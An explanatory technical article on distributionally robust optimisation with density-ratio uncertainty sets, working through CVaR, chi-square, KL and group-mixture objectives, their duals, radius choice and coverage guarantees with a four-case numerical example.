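# Distributionally robust optimisation with density-ratio uncertainty sets, and what imperfect estimates of the worst case cost

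## What is a density-ratio uncertainty set?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or training a statistical model, when the exact probability distribution it will be applied to is unknown. The analyst specifies a set of candidate distributions, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set, and picks the decision or model that minimises the highest expected loss over the set. A density-ratio uncertainty set describes each candidate by how many times as likely each case is under that candidate as under the distribution of the training data.

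In machine learning, DRO is mainly used to guard against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists medical imaging and the perception systems of self-driving cars among the applications where such shifts are well documented. Shifts can have ordinary causes, such as a hospital changing its scanner, or a company selling a speech recogniser trained mostly on one accent in a region where people speak with another.

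### Risk, and what an average can hide

Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a case z, which is usually an input x together with its correct label y. The loss might be the squared error of a forecast, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss under a stated distribution of z, so a model has a separate risk for each distribution.

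The training distribution P is unknown, so the risk under P has to be estimated from a sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the principle behind most learning algorithms, therefore chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) justifies this by noting that, for any fixed model and independent draws from P, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the risk under P. If the test cases come from another distribution Q, the average is still an unbiased estimate of the risk under P, but the risk we need is the one under Q.

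*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) shows how far apart the two risks can be in an experiment on film-review sentences. In about 95% of the dataset, a meaningless opening word, "So,", went together with a positive label. A small network trained by ERM learned this shortcut. It classified 95% of the test sentences correctly on average, but only about 2% in the worst group, where the shortcut gave the wrong label. A model of any size can fail almost completely on a group that makes up a few per cent of the data and lose only a few points of average accuracy, but a test distribution made up of that group alone would expose the failure.

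The same thing happens in a small example. Let P give probability 1/4 to each of four cases, and let a model have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on them. Its risk under P is 1.6/4 = 0.4. The fourth case contributes 0.25 of that, so the model's risk depends heavily on how often the fourth case occurs.

### From a distribution to a ratio

When there are finitely many cases, the density ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z) is the probability of case z under Q divided by its probability under P. A case with a ratio of 2 is twice as likely under Q as under P, and a case with a ratio of 0 does not occur under Q. For continuous data, p and q are densities, and the general notation is w = dQ/dP. The density ratio is also called the likelihood ratio or the importance weight.

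The ratio is useful because it turns a risk under Q into an average under P. Start from the risk under Q, then multiply and divide each term by p(z):

Σ q(z) ℓ(θ, z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · ℓ(θ, z) = Σ p(z) w(z) ℓ(θ, z)

The rest of the subject builds on the change-of-measure identity, E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w ℓ]. It lets the analyst, who has no cases from Q, estimate the expected loss under Q using only cases from P and the ratio w.

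Take the ratio (0, 0, 2, 2) in the four-case example. It removes the two easy cases and doubles the two hard ones.

| Case | Loss | Probability under P | Ratio w | Probability under Q | Contribution to the risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The risk rises from 0.4 to 0.65. Averaging the weighted losses under P gives the same answer: (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 2.0)/4 = 0.65. Only the mix of cases has changed, not the model or its four losses.

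A function w is the density ratio of some distribution Q to P exactly when w is non-negative and its average under P, Σ p(z) w(z), is 1. This is because the probabilities under Q are the products p(z) w(z), which form a distribution if and only if they are non-negative and sum to 1. In the four-case example, the possible ratios are therefore exactly the lists of four non-negative numbers that add up to 4, so no case can have a ratio above 4.

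The second condition is easy to overlook in practice. The weights (2, 2, 2, 2) would double the measured loss to 0.8, but they don't correspond to any distribution. Michel and colleagues point out that, unless constrained, a procedure searching for bad ratios will inflate the loss in this way, by giving the dataset a total weight greater than 1.

The identity also requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. When this holds, the ratio exists by the Radon–Nikodym theorem and is unique except on events with zero probability under P. When it fails, the identity fails too. Suppose Q moves a tenth of its probability to a fifth case that never occurs under P, where the loss is 3.0, and spreads the rest evenly over the original four. The true risk is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Weighting each of the original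 cases by 0.9 gives 0.36, because the weighted average omits the fifth case. Density ratios can therefore describe changes in how often known kinds of case occur, but not a shift to new kinds.

Sets built on Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, do allow new cases. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) mention this alternative in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but add that such sets remain hard to compute with except under restrictive conditions.

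The ratio can cover inputs and labels together or inputs alone. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same, so the label terms cancel and w(x, y) simplifies to q(x)/p(x). Duchi and Namkoong let both distributions change, which makes their set larger and their method more conservative.

### One ratio or many

If the analyst knows Q, a single density ratio is enough. Importance weighting multiplies each training loss by the ratio at that example, and the average of the weighted losses estimates the risk under Q. Minimising this average trains the model for Q. Often the analyst has inputs but no labels from Q and can estimate the ratio from those inputs, though errors in the estimate carry over into the result.

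DRO is for the analyst who cannot name a single Q. Let W be a set of density ratios, each non-negative with mean 1. The worst-case risk of a model is the supremum of its risk over W, and DRO chooses the model for which this is lowest:

min over θ of sup over w in W of E_P[ w(Z) ℓ(θ, Z) ]

The supremum of a collection of numbers is its least upper bound, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If some ratio in W attains it, the supremum is also the maximum, but sometimes none does. For example, if W contains every ratio that stays strictly below 2 in each of the four cases, the risk can get arbitrarily close to 0.65 without reaching it, so the supremum is 0.65 but there is no maximum.

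Adding a second model shows what the outer minimisation does. Model A is the earlier model, with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and model B has losses 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose W contains only three ratios.

| Ratio | Risk of model A | Risk of model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), no shift | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0), only the first two cases | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2), only the last two cases | 0.65 | 0.50 |
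| Worst of the three | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Minimising the risk under P selects model A, whose risk is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for model B. DRO selects model B because its worst-case risk is 0.50, compared with 0.65 for model A. Importance weighting selects the model with the lower risk in the row that the analyst believes describes the test data. But if the test data consist of the first two cases, DRO's choice has a risk of 0.40, compared with 0.15 for model A. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that DRO is not guaranteed to beat ERM under shifts other than the worst one.

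The inner problem is like a game in which the model is chosen first and an opponent then picks the ratio that gives it the highest expected loss. Michel and colleagues call the solution of this inner problem the adversary. The field also uses the word for the procedure, or the second model, that searches for that solution. Neither use implies malice. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the inner problem "nature's subproblem". The solution depends on the model. If model A's high loss had fallen on the first case, the worst of the three ratios would have been (2, 2, 0, 0).

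An uncertainty set can also be used with criteria other than the worst case. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) considers DRO alongside distributionally favourable optimisation, which minimises the risk under the best distribution in the set. In the example, this would select model A, whose best-case risk is 0.15. The Hurwicz criterion, an older compromise, gives the worst case weight λ and the best case weight 1 − λ. It selects model B when λ exceeds 0.625.

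The size of W also matters a lot. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes the two extremes. With only one distribution in the set, DRO reduces to ordinary optimisation of an expected value, so importance weighting is DRO with a single ratio. If the set contains every distribution on the possible cases, probabilities no longer matter and the objective is the largest single loss, which is 1.0 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

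Useful sets lie in between, and analysts usually define them by a rule because a list would be endless. One rule caps the ratio. Shida and Ito (2025), in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, work with finitely many cases, as in the example here, and admit every distribution whose ratios are at most 1 + d. With d = 1 the cap is 2, and (0, 0, 2, 2) is the worst ratio for both models. Another rule limits an f-divergence instead of the individual ratios. An f-divergence is an average under P of a convex function of the ratio, and it measures how far Q is from P. The rule determines which losses the worst case emphasises. The cap, for instance, leads to a tail average called CVaR.

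Michel and colleagues want an uncertainty set to include the test distributions that matter without being so pessimistic that no model can do well on all of it. These requirements can conflict. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) compares methods on a wine-quality dataset, adjusting prediction intervals on white wines with the aim of containing the true value for 90% of red wines. Uncorrected intervals fell short of 90%, as did intervals corrected with one estimated density ratio, because the estimate was imperfect. Guarding against every distribution within a given KL divergence (one of the f-divergences) overshot the target and made the intervals extremely wide. A smaller set, which kept the divergence limit but allowed only ratios that rise wherever the estimated ratio rises, reached 90% without widening the intervals excessively.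 The estimated ratio's values were too inaccurate to use directly, but the estimate was still good enough to rule out most of the larger set.

### Where the idea came from

The worst-case rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, which minimise the largest risk. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) applied theorems about two-person zero-sum games to statistical decisions and proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. His general problem assumes that the true distribution belongs to a known class, and DRO starts from almost the same assumption.

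In the tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich reduces the maximin rule to an instruction to assume the worst, and stresses that it attaches no probabilities to the possible states of the world. DRO likewise attaches no probabilities to the candidate distributions, although each candidate assigns exact probabilities to cases.

The next step came from operations research, the study of planning and logistics decisions. Kuhn and colleagues, like Rahimian and Mehrotra, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order with the best expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst value of each uncertain quantity within a set. It received little attention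 until several groups revived it in the late 1990s. Critics found it too conservative because it treats every value in the set alike, and their complaint renewed interest in Scarf's approach, which Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye named distributionally robust optimisation in 2010.

Early uncertainty sets were defined by moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, so such sets always include implausible distributions. To address this, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed in 2013 sets that contain every distribution within some divergence of a reference distribution, typically the observed data. Limiting such a divergence puts a condition on the density ratio between each distribution and the reference.

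Importance weighting developed separately from DRO. Kimura and Hino trace the underlying sampling technique to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris in 1951, and its use against covariate shift to Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. In machine learning, Duchi and Namkoong connect the two by describing their version of DRO as importance weighting "without a known target domain".

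## Which worst-case objective does each kind of set produce?

The rule that defines an uncertainty set W determines each model's worst ratio, and therefore the objective that DRO minimises. The table shows four common rules applied to model A, whose losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. In every row, w must also be non-negative and average 1 under P. The radius ρ (rho) is the largest divergence from P that a set allows.

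| Uncertainty set | Condition on w | Worst ratio for the four cases | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, B = 2 | w ≤ 2 in every case | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.65 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 0.1 | half the mean of (w − 1)² is at most 0.1 | (0.62, 0.75, 0.87, 1.76) | 0.56 |
| KL ball, ρ = 0.31 | the mean of w log w is at most 0.31 | (0.41, 0.50, 0.61, 2.48) | 0.70 |
| Mixtures of two groups, cases 1 and 4 and cases 2 and 3 | w = π(2, 0, 0, 2) + (1 − π)(0, 2, 2, 0), with π between 0 and 1 | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.55 |

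The sizes of these sets are on different scales, so the last column doesn't rank the rules by strictness.

Each objective also has a dual form, which replaces the maximisation over ratios with an equivalent minimisation over one or more extra numbers. DRO then becomes a single minimisation over the model's parameters and these extra numbers. Duchi and Namkoong note that for f-divergence sets this problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters.

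### A cap on the ratio gives CVaR

If no ratio may exceed B, the worst distribution makes the highest losses B times as likely and gives the rest zero probability. Probabilities must sum to 1, so only a fraction 1/B of the original cases can receive the full ratio. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean loss over the worst 1/B of cases, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α = 1/B. With B = 2, it is the mean of 0.3 and 1.0, which is 0.65.

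The fraction need not be a whole number of cases. With B = 1.6, the worst 62.5% of four cases is two and a half cases, so the worst ratio is (0, 0.8, 1.6, 1.6) and the risk is 0.56. A cap of 1 gives the ordinary mean and a cap of 4 gives the largest single loss, the two extremes described earlier.

The dual takes only a few steps to derive. Choose any number η (eta) and any w in the set. Because w averages 1, we can subtract η from the loss and add it back outside the average:

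E[w ℓ] = η + E[w (ℓ − η)] ≤ η + B · E[(ℓ − η)+]

Here (x)+ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and gives the positive ones the largest ratio allowed. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The bound is exact if w equals B for losses above η and 0 for losses below it. Some w in the set meets this condition when η is the threshold at which the worst 1/B of losses begins, so the smallest bound is the worst-case risk:

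CVaR = min over η of { η + B · E[(ℓ − η)+] }

For model A with B = 2, η = 0 gives a bound of 0.80 and η = 0.5 gives 0.75. Any η from 0.2 to 0.3 gives the exact value, 0.65.

CVaR can also be interpreted in terms of subpopulations. Duchi and Namkoong explain that a distribution Q satisfies the cap exactly when P is a mixture of Q and some other distribution, with Q's share at least α. Minimising CVaR therefore protects the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, without the analyst having to know which one it is.

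The dual has a kink wherever a loss equals η, which is awkward for solvers that rely on derivatives. Shida and Ito, who call the capped set a density-ratio ball, remove the kink by rewriting the condition w ≤ B as w log(w/B) ≤ 0. The two conditions describe the same set, but the second uses a strictly convex function. The term B(ℓ − η)+ for each case then becomes

B · λ · exp((ℓ − η)/λ − 1)

where every case has its own non-negative multiplier λ (lambda). If ℓ exceeds η, the best choice is λ = ℓ − η, and the expression equals B(ℓ − η) again. Otherwise it shrinks to 0 as λ does. For smooth convex losses, the result is a smooth convex problem whose only added constraints keep the multipliers non-negative. The price is one extra variable per case. This is unimportant for the 50 locations in their experiment, but a training set of a million examples would need a million multipliers.

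### A chi-square ball gives the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The chi-square divergence is half the mean of (w − 1)², or equivalently half the variance of the ratio. Write μ for the mean loss under P and Var for its variance. Since w − 1 averages 0,

E[w ℓ] − μ = E[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)] ≤ √(E[(w − 1)²]) · √Var ≤ √(2ρ Var)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which becomes an equality when w − 1 is proportional to ℓ − μ. The worst ratio is therefore linear in the loss, w = 1 + √(2ρ/Var) · (ℓ − μ), and the worst-case risk is μ + √(2ρ Var).

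Model A's losses have variance 0.125. With ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 + √0.025, or about 0.56. Unlike under the cap, every case keeps some weight, and the easiest has a ratio of 0.62.

The formula holds only while the straight line stays non-negative, which for model A means ρ up to about 0.69. At ρ = 1, it would give the first case a ratio of −0.2, which no distribution can have. Raising the loss on that case would then lower the objective, so a worse model would score better. The true worst-case ratio is 0 for the first case, and solving again for the others gives a worst-case risk of 0.898 instead of the formula's 0.900. The gap is small at ρ = 1, but at ρ = 1.5 the formula gives 1.01, which is more than any loss in the example.

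A dual that remains exact at every radius comes from the same steps as for the cap, with Cauchy–Schwarz in place of the upper limit B. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give it as

min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √(E[(ℓ − η)+²]) }

The worst-case density ratio is proportional to (ℓ − η)+ at the optimal η. For model A with ρ = 0.1, that η is −0.39, which is below every loss, so all four cases keep some weight. Shida and Ito recommend solving a dual of this kind rather than directly minimising the mean plus the standard deviation, because the standard deviation may not be convex in the decision variables.

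Papers scale this divergence differently, so their radii need converting. Kuhn and colleagues omit the factor of one half, so a radius of 0.1 here is 0.2 in their notation. Shida and Ito limit the square root of the mean of (w − 1)², so the same radius is about 0.45 in theirs.

### A KL ball gives exponential tilting

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of Q from P is the mean of w log w under P. To find the worst ratio, subtract λ times this divergence from the risk and maximise over w, keeping the mean of w at 1. Setting the derivative to zero in each case makes log w equal to ℓ/λ plus a constant, so

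w = exp(ℓ/λ) / E[exp(ℓ/λ)]

Exponential tilting multiplies the density ratio by e, about 2.72, each time the loss rises by λ. A large λ leaves the ratios close to 1, and a small one concentrates the weight on the highest losses. With λ = 1, model A's risk under the tilted distribution is 0.54 and the divergence is 0.075. With λ = 0.5, they rise to 0.70 and 0.31.

The dual follows from a general result. For the ball that a convex function f defines, Duchi and Namkoong give the worst-case risk as the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0 and η, of

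E[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η

where f*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. For KL, f(t) = t log t − t + 1 and f*(s) = exp(s) − 1. The best η is then λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], which leaves a minimisation over one number:

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

At ρ = 0.31, the minimum is at λ = 0.5, where the two terms, about 0.155 and 0.546, add up to the risk of 0.70.

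Because the exponential grows quickly, KL sets are sensitive to rare, very large losses. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case risk over a KL set is finite only if the loss has a moment generating function, meaning that the mean of exp(tℓ) is finite for some positive t. A log-normal loss, a standard model for insurance claims, has finite moments of every order but fails this condition, so its worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius. A finite second moment is enough to keep the worst-case risk finite over a chi-square ball, and a finite mean is enough under a cap.

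The three objectives are members or limits of one family, indexed by a power k that sets how fast the divergence grows at large density ratios. KL is the limit k = 1, chi-square is k = 2, and CVaR corresponds to k = ∞. At the same radius, a lower k gives a larger ball and a more cautious objective. At ρ = 0.31, for instance, model A's worst-case risk is 0.68 with chi-square and 0.70 with KL. Duchi and Namkoong tested this ordering in a 2018 simulation. They trained linear classifiers with k = 1.5, 2 and 4, then rotated the true decision boundary. ERM had the lowest average loss without a shift, and k = 1.5 had the lowest under large shifts.

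### Mixtures of named groups give the maximum group risk

In group DRO, the analyst names the groups in advance, such as hospitals or accents, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the group distributions. If group g has mixture weight π_g and risk R_g, the risk under the mixture is the weighted average Σ π_g R_g. This average is at most the largest group risk, and equals it when all the weight is on the worst group, so the worst-case risk is the maximum group risk.

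The dual of the worst-case problem over group weights π_g finds the smallest number t for which every group's risk is at most t. Training can therefore minimise t subject to one constraint per group. Group DRO algorithms instead adjust the weights π_g during training.

In the table, cases 1 and 4 form a group with risk 0.55, and cases 2 and 3 form a group with risk 0.25. The maximum, 0.55, is below the 0.65 given by the cap B = 2. It cannot exceed 0.65, because each group contains half the data, so no mixture of the groups makes any case more than twice as likely. In general, if every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the maximum group risk is at most the CVaR at level α. Knowing the groups makes the objective less pessimistic, provided they are the groups that matter. If cases 3 and 4 had formed a group, both objectives would have equalled 0.65.

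Minimising CVaR can sometimes find the group solution without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong analyse data from a mixture of Gaussian populations, where the task is to choose one point with low squared distance to the observations. At α = 1, minimising CVaR gives the overall mean. As α approaches 0, the solution moves to the point that minimises the maximum population risk. They describe the example as stylised, and its populations differ only in their means.

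### Why the worst ratio follows the loss

For the cap, the chi-square ball and the KL ball, there is always a worst ratio that depends only on a case's loss and never decreases as the loss increases. But in the group row of the table, the easiest case has a ratio of 2 and the second-hardest has a ratio of 0.

This is because the first three rules limit the ratio's values regardless of which cases receive them. When cases are equally likely, as in the example, swapping the ratios of two cases never breaks such a rule. If a low-loss case has a higher ratio than a high-loss case, swapping the two raises the risk, so the original ratio was not the worst. For example, the ratio (2, 0, 0, 2) satisfies the cap and gives a risk of 0.55, but swapping its first and third entries gives (0, 0, 2, 2) and a risk of 0.65. If two cases have equal losses, giving both the average of their ratios leaves the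 risk unchanged, and it cannot break the rule because the sets are convex. The group set does not allow the same swap, since (0, 0, 2, 2) is not a mixture of the two groups.

For cases with unequal probabilities, the property follows from Levy and colleagues' formula for the worst ratio, which is the derivative of the convex conjugate evaluated at (ℓ − η)/λ. Only the loss ℓ differs between cases in this expression, and the derivative of a convex function never decreases.

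Under these three sets, an example's weight does not depend on why its loss is high, so a mislabelled example and a correctly labelled but difficult one receive the same weight if their losses are equal. Analysts who know more about the likely shift can add that knowledge to the set by naming groups or by letting only some variables shift.

Another consequence is that all three objectives are averages of CVaRs at different levels. Duchi and Namkoong state this for f-divergence sets in general, using a result known as the Kusuoka representation. For model A and the chi-square ball with ρ = 0.1, the average looks like this:

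| Part of the data | Mean loss | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| All four cases | 0.40 | 0.621 |
| Worst three | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Worst two | 0.65 | 0.063 |
| Worst one | 1.00 | 0.221 |

The weighted average is again 0.56. At this radius the objective is mostly the ordinary mean, with most of the remaining weight on the single worst case, whereas the cap B = 2 puts all its weight on the two worst cases.

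### A hard constraint or a penalty

An analyst can also allow every distribution and penalise its distance from P, rather than forbid distributions beyond a radius. The penalised objective is the supremum of E[w ℓ] − λD(w), where D is the divergence and λ is now a penalty coefficient that the analyst fixes in advance. A KL penalty gives λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], a smooth approximation to the maximum loss. For a chi-square penalty, Levy and colleagues show that if λ is at least the gap between the mean and the smallest loss, the objective is the mean plus Var/(2λ). A chi-square constraint adds a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance.

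The constrained objective is the minimum over λ of the penalised objective plus λρ. For model A with ρ = 0.1, the minimum is at λ = 0.79, where both problems have the same worst ratio. The risk under that ratio is 0.56, but the penalised objective is 0.48 because it subtracts the penalty. A penalised training objective is therefore a worst-case risk only after λρ is added back.

A fixed penalty weight λ also produces a different radius for each model. Model B, with losses 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, has a variance of only 0.0025. At λ = 0.79, the worst distribution for model A is at a divergence of 0.1 from P, but model B's is at 0.002, because moving further would raise model B's risk by less than it would raise the penalty. A constraint applies the same range of shifts to both models. It suits an analyst who can say how large a shift to expect and wants a bound on the risk within that range.

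Penalties have a computational advantage. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues give algorithms that need a number of gradient evaluations that doesn't depend on the size of the training set. To come within ε of the optimum, this number grows as 1/(λε²) for the chi-square penalty, ρ/ε³ for the chi-square constraint and 1/(αε²) for CVaR, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also cite earlier work by Namkoong and Duchi, in which stochastic gradient methods applied directly to the dual of the chi-square constraint failed to converge in practice.

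### What the radius means, and how to choose it

The cap B is the easiest size to interpret. It is the largest factor by which any case can become more common, and 1/B is the share of the smallest subpopulation that the set fully protects. For a chi-square ball, √(2ρ) is the number of standard deviations added to the mean loss, as long as the ratios stay non-negative. A KL radius is the average log ratio under Q, which is harder to relate to a concrete shift. Group DRO has no radius, so the choice of groups alone determines the size of its set.

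The first three sets can be compared by the size of the subpopulations they include. To include every subpopulation with a share of at least α, a cap needs B = 1/α, a chi-square ball needs ρ = (1/α − 1)/2, and a KL ball needs ρ = log(1/α). For a share of one half, these are B = 2, ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.69, and model A's worst-case risks are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The balls give higher values because they also contain distributions that make the fourth case more than twice as likely. A cap therefore gives the least pessimistic objective of the three for an analyst concerned with subpopulations of a given size.

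The radius also depends on what the set is meant to cover. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, from a fixed one. The shrinking radius allows for sampling error when the test distribution is still P. Only the fixed radius continues to protect against a shift away from P as the sample grows.

Shida and Ito recommend a chi-square ball if overall performance matters most and a density-ratio ball if the worst losses matter most. For m equally likely cases, they suggest thinking of the density-ratio cap B in terms of how many cases are averaged, because the objective is the mean of the m/B highest losses when m/B is a whole number.

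Their 2025 experiment shows the effect of a cap that doesn't match the analyst's concern. A robot patrols 50 locations, and the loss at a location is the expected number of steps before the robot first reaches it. Nobody knows where an incident will occur, so the reference distribution is uniform. The table gives the results, in steps, for one of the four maps.

| Design | Mean over all locations | Worst half | Worst quarter | Worst location |
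|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 346.1 | 429.2 | 499.8 | 669.5 |
| Cap B = 2 | 348.8 | 425.9 | 489.0 | 656.5 |
| Cap B = 4 | 363.5 | 435.2 | 479.2 | 644.1 |
| Cap B = 50 | 386.3 | 467.0 | 523.7 | 576.6 |

Each design has the lowest value in the column it optimises. The cap of 50 cuts the time to the worst location by about 14% and raises the overall mean by about 12%. It also takes longer than the ordinary design over the worst quarter, at 523.7 steps against 499.8.

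An analyst with no particular subpopulation size in mind can use the data to choose the radius. Duchi and Namkoong propose sorting the training examples by the value of the response, dividing them into five equal groups and holding out a fifth of each. The analyst then trains models with several radii and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. If a small sample from a subpopulation with worse-than-average performance is available, the analyst can tune the radius on that instead. Both methods did well in their simulations, although average performance was moderately worse. Both are heuristics, and the formal guarantee still covers only the shifts inside the chosen set.

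Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to two common ways of setting the radius. One is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but that level has no particular connection to good performance on new data. The other is to pick the radius with the lowest cross-validated cost, which ignores robustness. They suggest measuring robustness separately, by how fast the worst-case risk rises as the set starts to grow from P alone. For smooth f-divergences such as chi-square and KL, this sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss. For a cap B just above 1, model A's sensitivity is instead its mean loss minus its smallest loss, or 0.3 per unit of B, because loosening the cap slightly only removes weight from the easiest case.

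Gotoh and colleagues then plot expected cost against sensitivity for a range of radii and let the decision-maker choose a point on the curve. The running example has only two points. Model A has a mean loss of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and model B has 0.45 and 0.05. Choosing B over A raises the mean loss by 0.05 and reduces the sensitivity to a seventh. DRO selects model B whenever the chi-square radius exceeds about 0.014, or the cap exceeds 1.2.

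## What does the exact worst-case guarantee promise?

Suppose an analyst can compute the worst-case risk exactly, using P itself and not a sample from it. Let w* be the density ratio of the actual test distribution. If w* belongs to W, then for every model

E_P[w* ℓ] ≤ sup over w in W of E_P[w ℓ]

The proof is immediate, since no member of a collection exceeds its supremum. It requires W to contain w*, which is the coverage condition.

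For example, a true ratio of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 2) satisfies the cap B = 2. Models A and B then have test risks of about 0.61 and 0.48, below their worst-case risks of 0.65 and 0.50.

The bound holds for any model, including one trained by ERM, so an analyst can use it to audit a model without retraining it. DRO finds the model with the smallest bound, as Duchi and Namkoong point out. The bound applies to the average loss, so individual cases can still have much higher losses.

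Ensuring that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution is harder when the model itself changes the data. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, study cases such as credit scoring, where applicants respond to the lender's rule. Each model then has its own test distribution, and the analyst has to predict all of them. Xue and Sun put a KL ball around each prediction, and their guarantee for a model holds only if the true distribution it produces lies inside that model's ball.

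### If the true ratio lies outside the set

The guarantee degrades gradually when coverage fails, provided the loss is bounded. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let w be any ratio in W. Then

E_P[w* ℓ] − E_P[w ℓ] = E_P[(w* − w)(ℓ − ½)] ≤ ½ E_P|w* − w|

The equality holds because w* − w averages 0, so subtracting ½ from the loss changes nothing. The inequality holds because ℓ − ½ lies between −½ and ½. The risk under w is at most the worst-case risk, so the test risk exceeds the worst-case risk by at most half the mean of |w* − w|. The ratio in W nearest to w* gives the tightest bound.

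Half the mean of |w* − w| is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Kuhn and colleagues prove that this distance also equals the largest difference in the mean of any function with values between 0 and 1, so no smaller term would work for every bounded loss.

If the set caps the density ratio at B, we get the ratio in the set nearest to the true ratio w* by lowering w* to B wherever it is higher and spreading the surplus over other cases. The extra term in the bound is then the mean of (w* − B)+. For example, if the true ratio is (0, 0, 1, 3) and the cap is 2, the extra term is 1/4. This raises the bound for model A from 0.65 to 0.90, which is above its actual risk of 0.825.

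The term is often pessimistic, because a missed shift raises the risk only if it moves probability towards high losses. Gui and colleagues make this precise for sets whose ratios must increase along a given ordering of the cases. How far the bound can fall short depends on the correlation between the part of the true ratio that breaks the ordering and the part of the loss that breaks it. If either part is zero, the worst case never understates the true risk.

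Suppose the ordering is cases 1 to 4, the cap is 2 and the true ratio is (0, 2, 0, 2). This ratio breaks the ordering and is 0.25 from the set in total variation distance. But model A's losses follow the ordering, so its bound of 0.65 still holds. Its risk under the true ratio is 0.60.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a different kind of guarantee that also depends on total variation distance. It uses one estimated density ratio to build a region meant to contain the outcome with a chosen probability. When the estimate is wrong, the guaranteed probability falls by the total variation distance between the estimated and true test distributions. If an analyst ignores the shift and sets the ratio to 1 everywhere, the guaranteed probability falls by the distance between P and Q.

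### Shifts that no density ratio describes

A shift to cases that never occur under P has no density ratio. Whether a divergence ball excludes such a shift depends on how fast the ball's convex function grows. In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) split a generalised divergence into the usual average over cases that occur under P and a term for new cases, which is their probability times the function's growth rate at infinity. This rate is infinite for KL and chi-square, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that gives new cases positive probability.

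Total variation has a growth rate of only ½. The earlier shift moved a tenth of the probability to a fifth case and gave the original four a ratio of 0.9. The original cases contribute 0.05 to the total variation distance and the new case contributes another 0.05, so a ball of radius 0.10 can include this shift. The worst case then puts the new probability on the highest loss in the whole space of possible cases, so the analyst must bound that loss. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature avoids the need for this bound by restricting total variation sets to distributions that have a density ratio.

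If losses never exceed 1, new cases can raise the risk only by a limited amount. When a share δ of the test cases is new and W covers the ratio among the rest, the risk is at most δ plus (1 − δ) times the worst-case risk. If losses are unbounded, new cases can raise the risk by any amount.

Wasserstein sets, by contrast, allow new cases. Kuhn and colleagues compare the Wasserstein distance to the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. Blanchet and colleagues say that divergence sets represent errors in the likelihoods, while Wasserstein sets represent errors in the outcomes themselves.

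Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and every image becomes slightly brighter. None of the new images occurred in training, so every density-ratio set excludes the shift, but a Wasserstein set of small radius contains it because each image has moved only a short distance. If a disease becomes twice as common, a density-ratio set with a cap of 2 contains the shift. A Wasserstein set would need a radius large enough to allow probability to move from images of healthy patients to images of sick ones.

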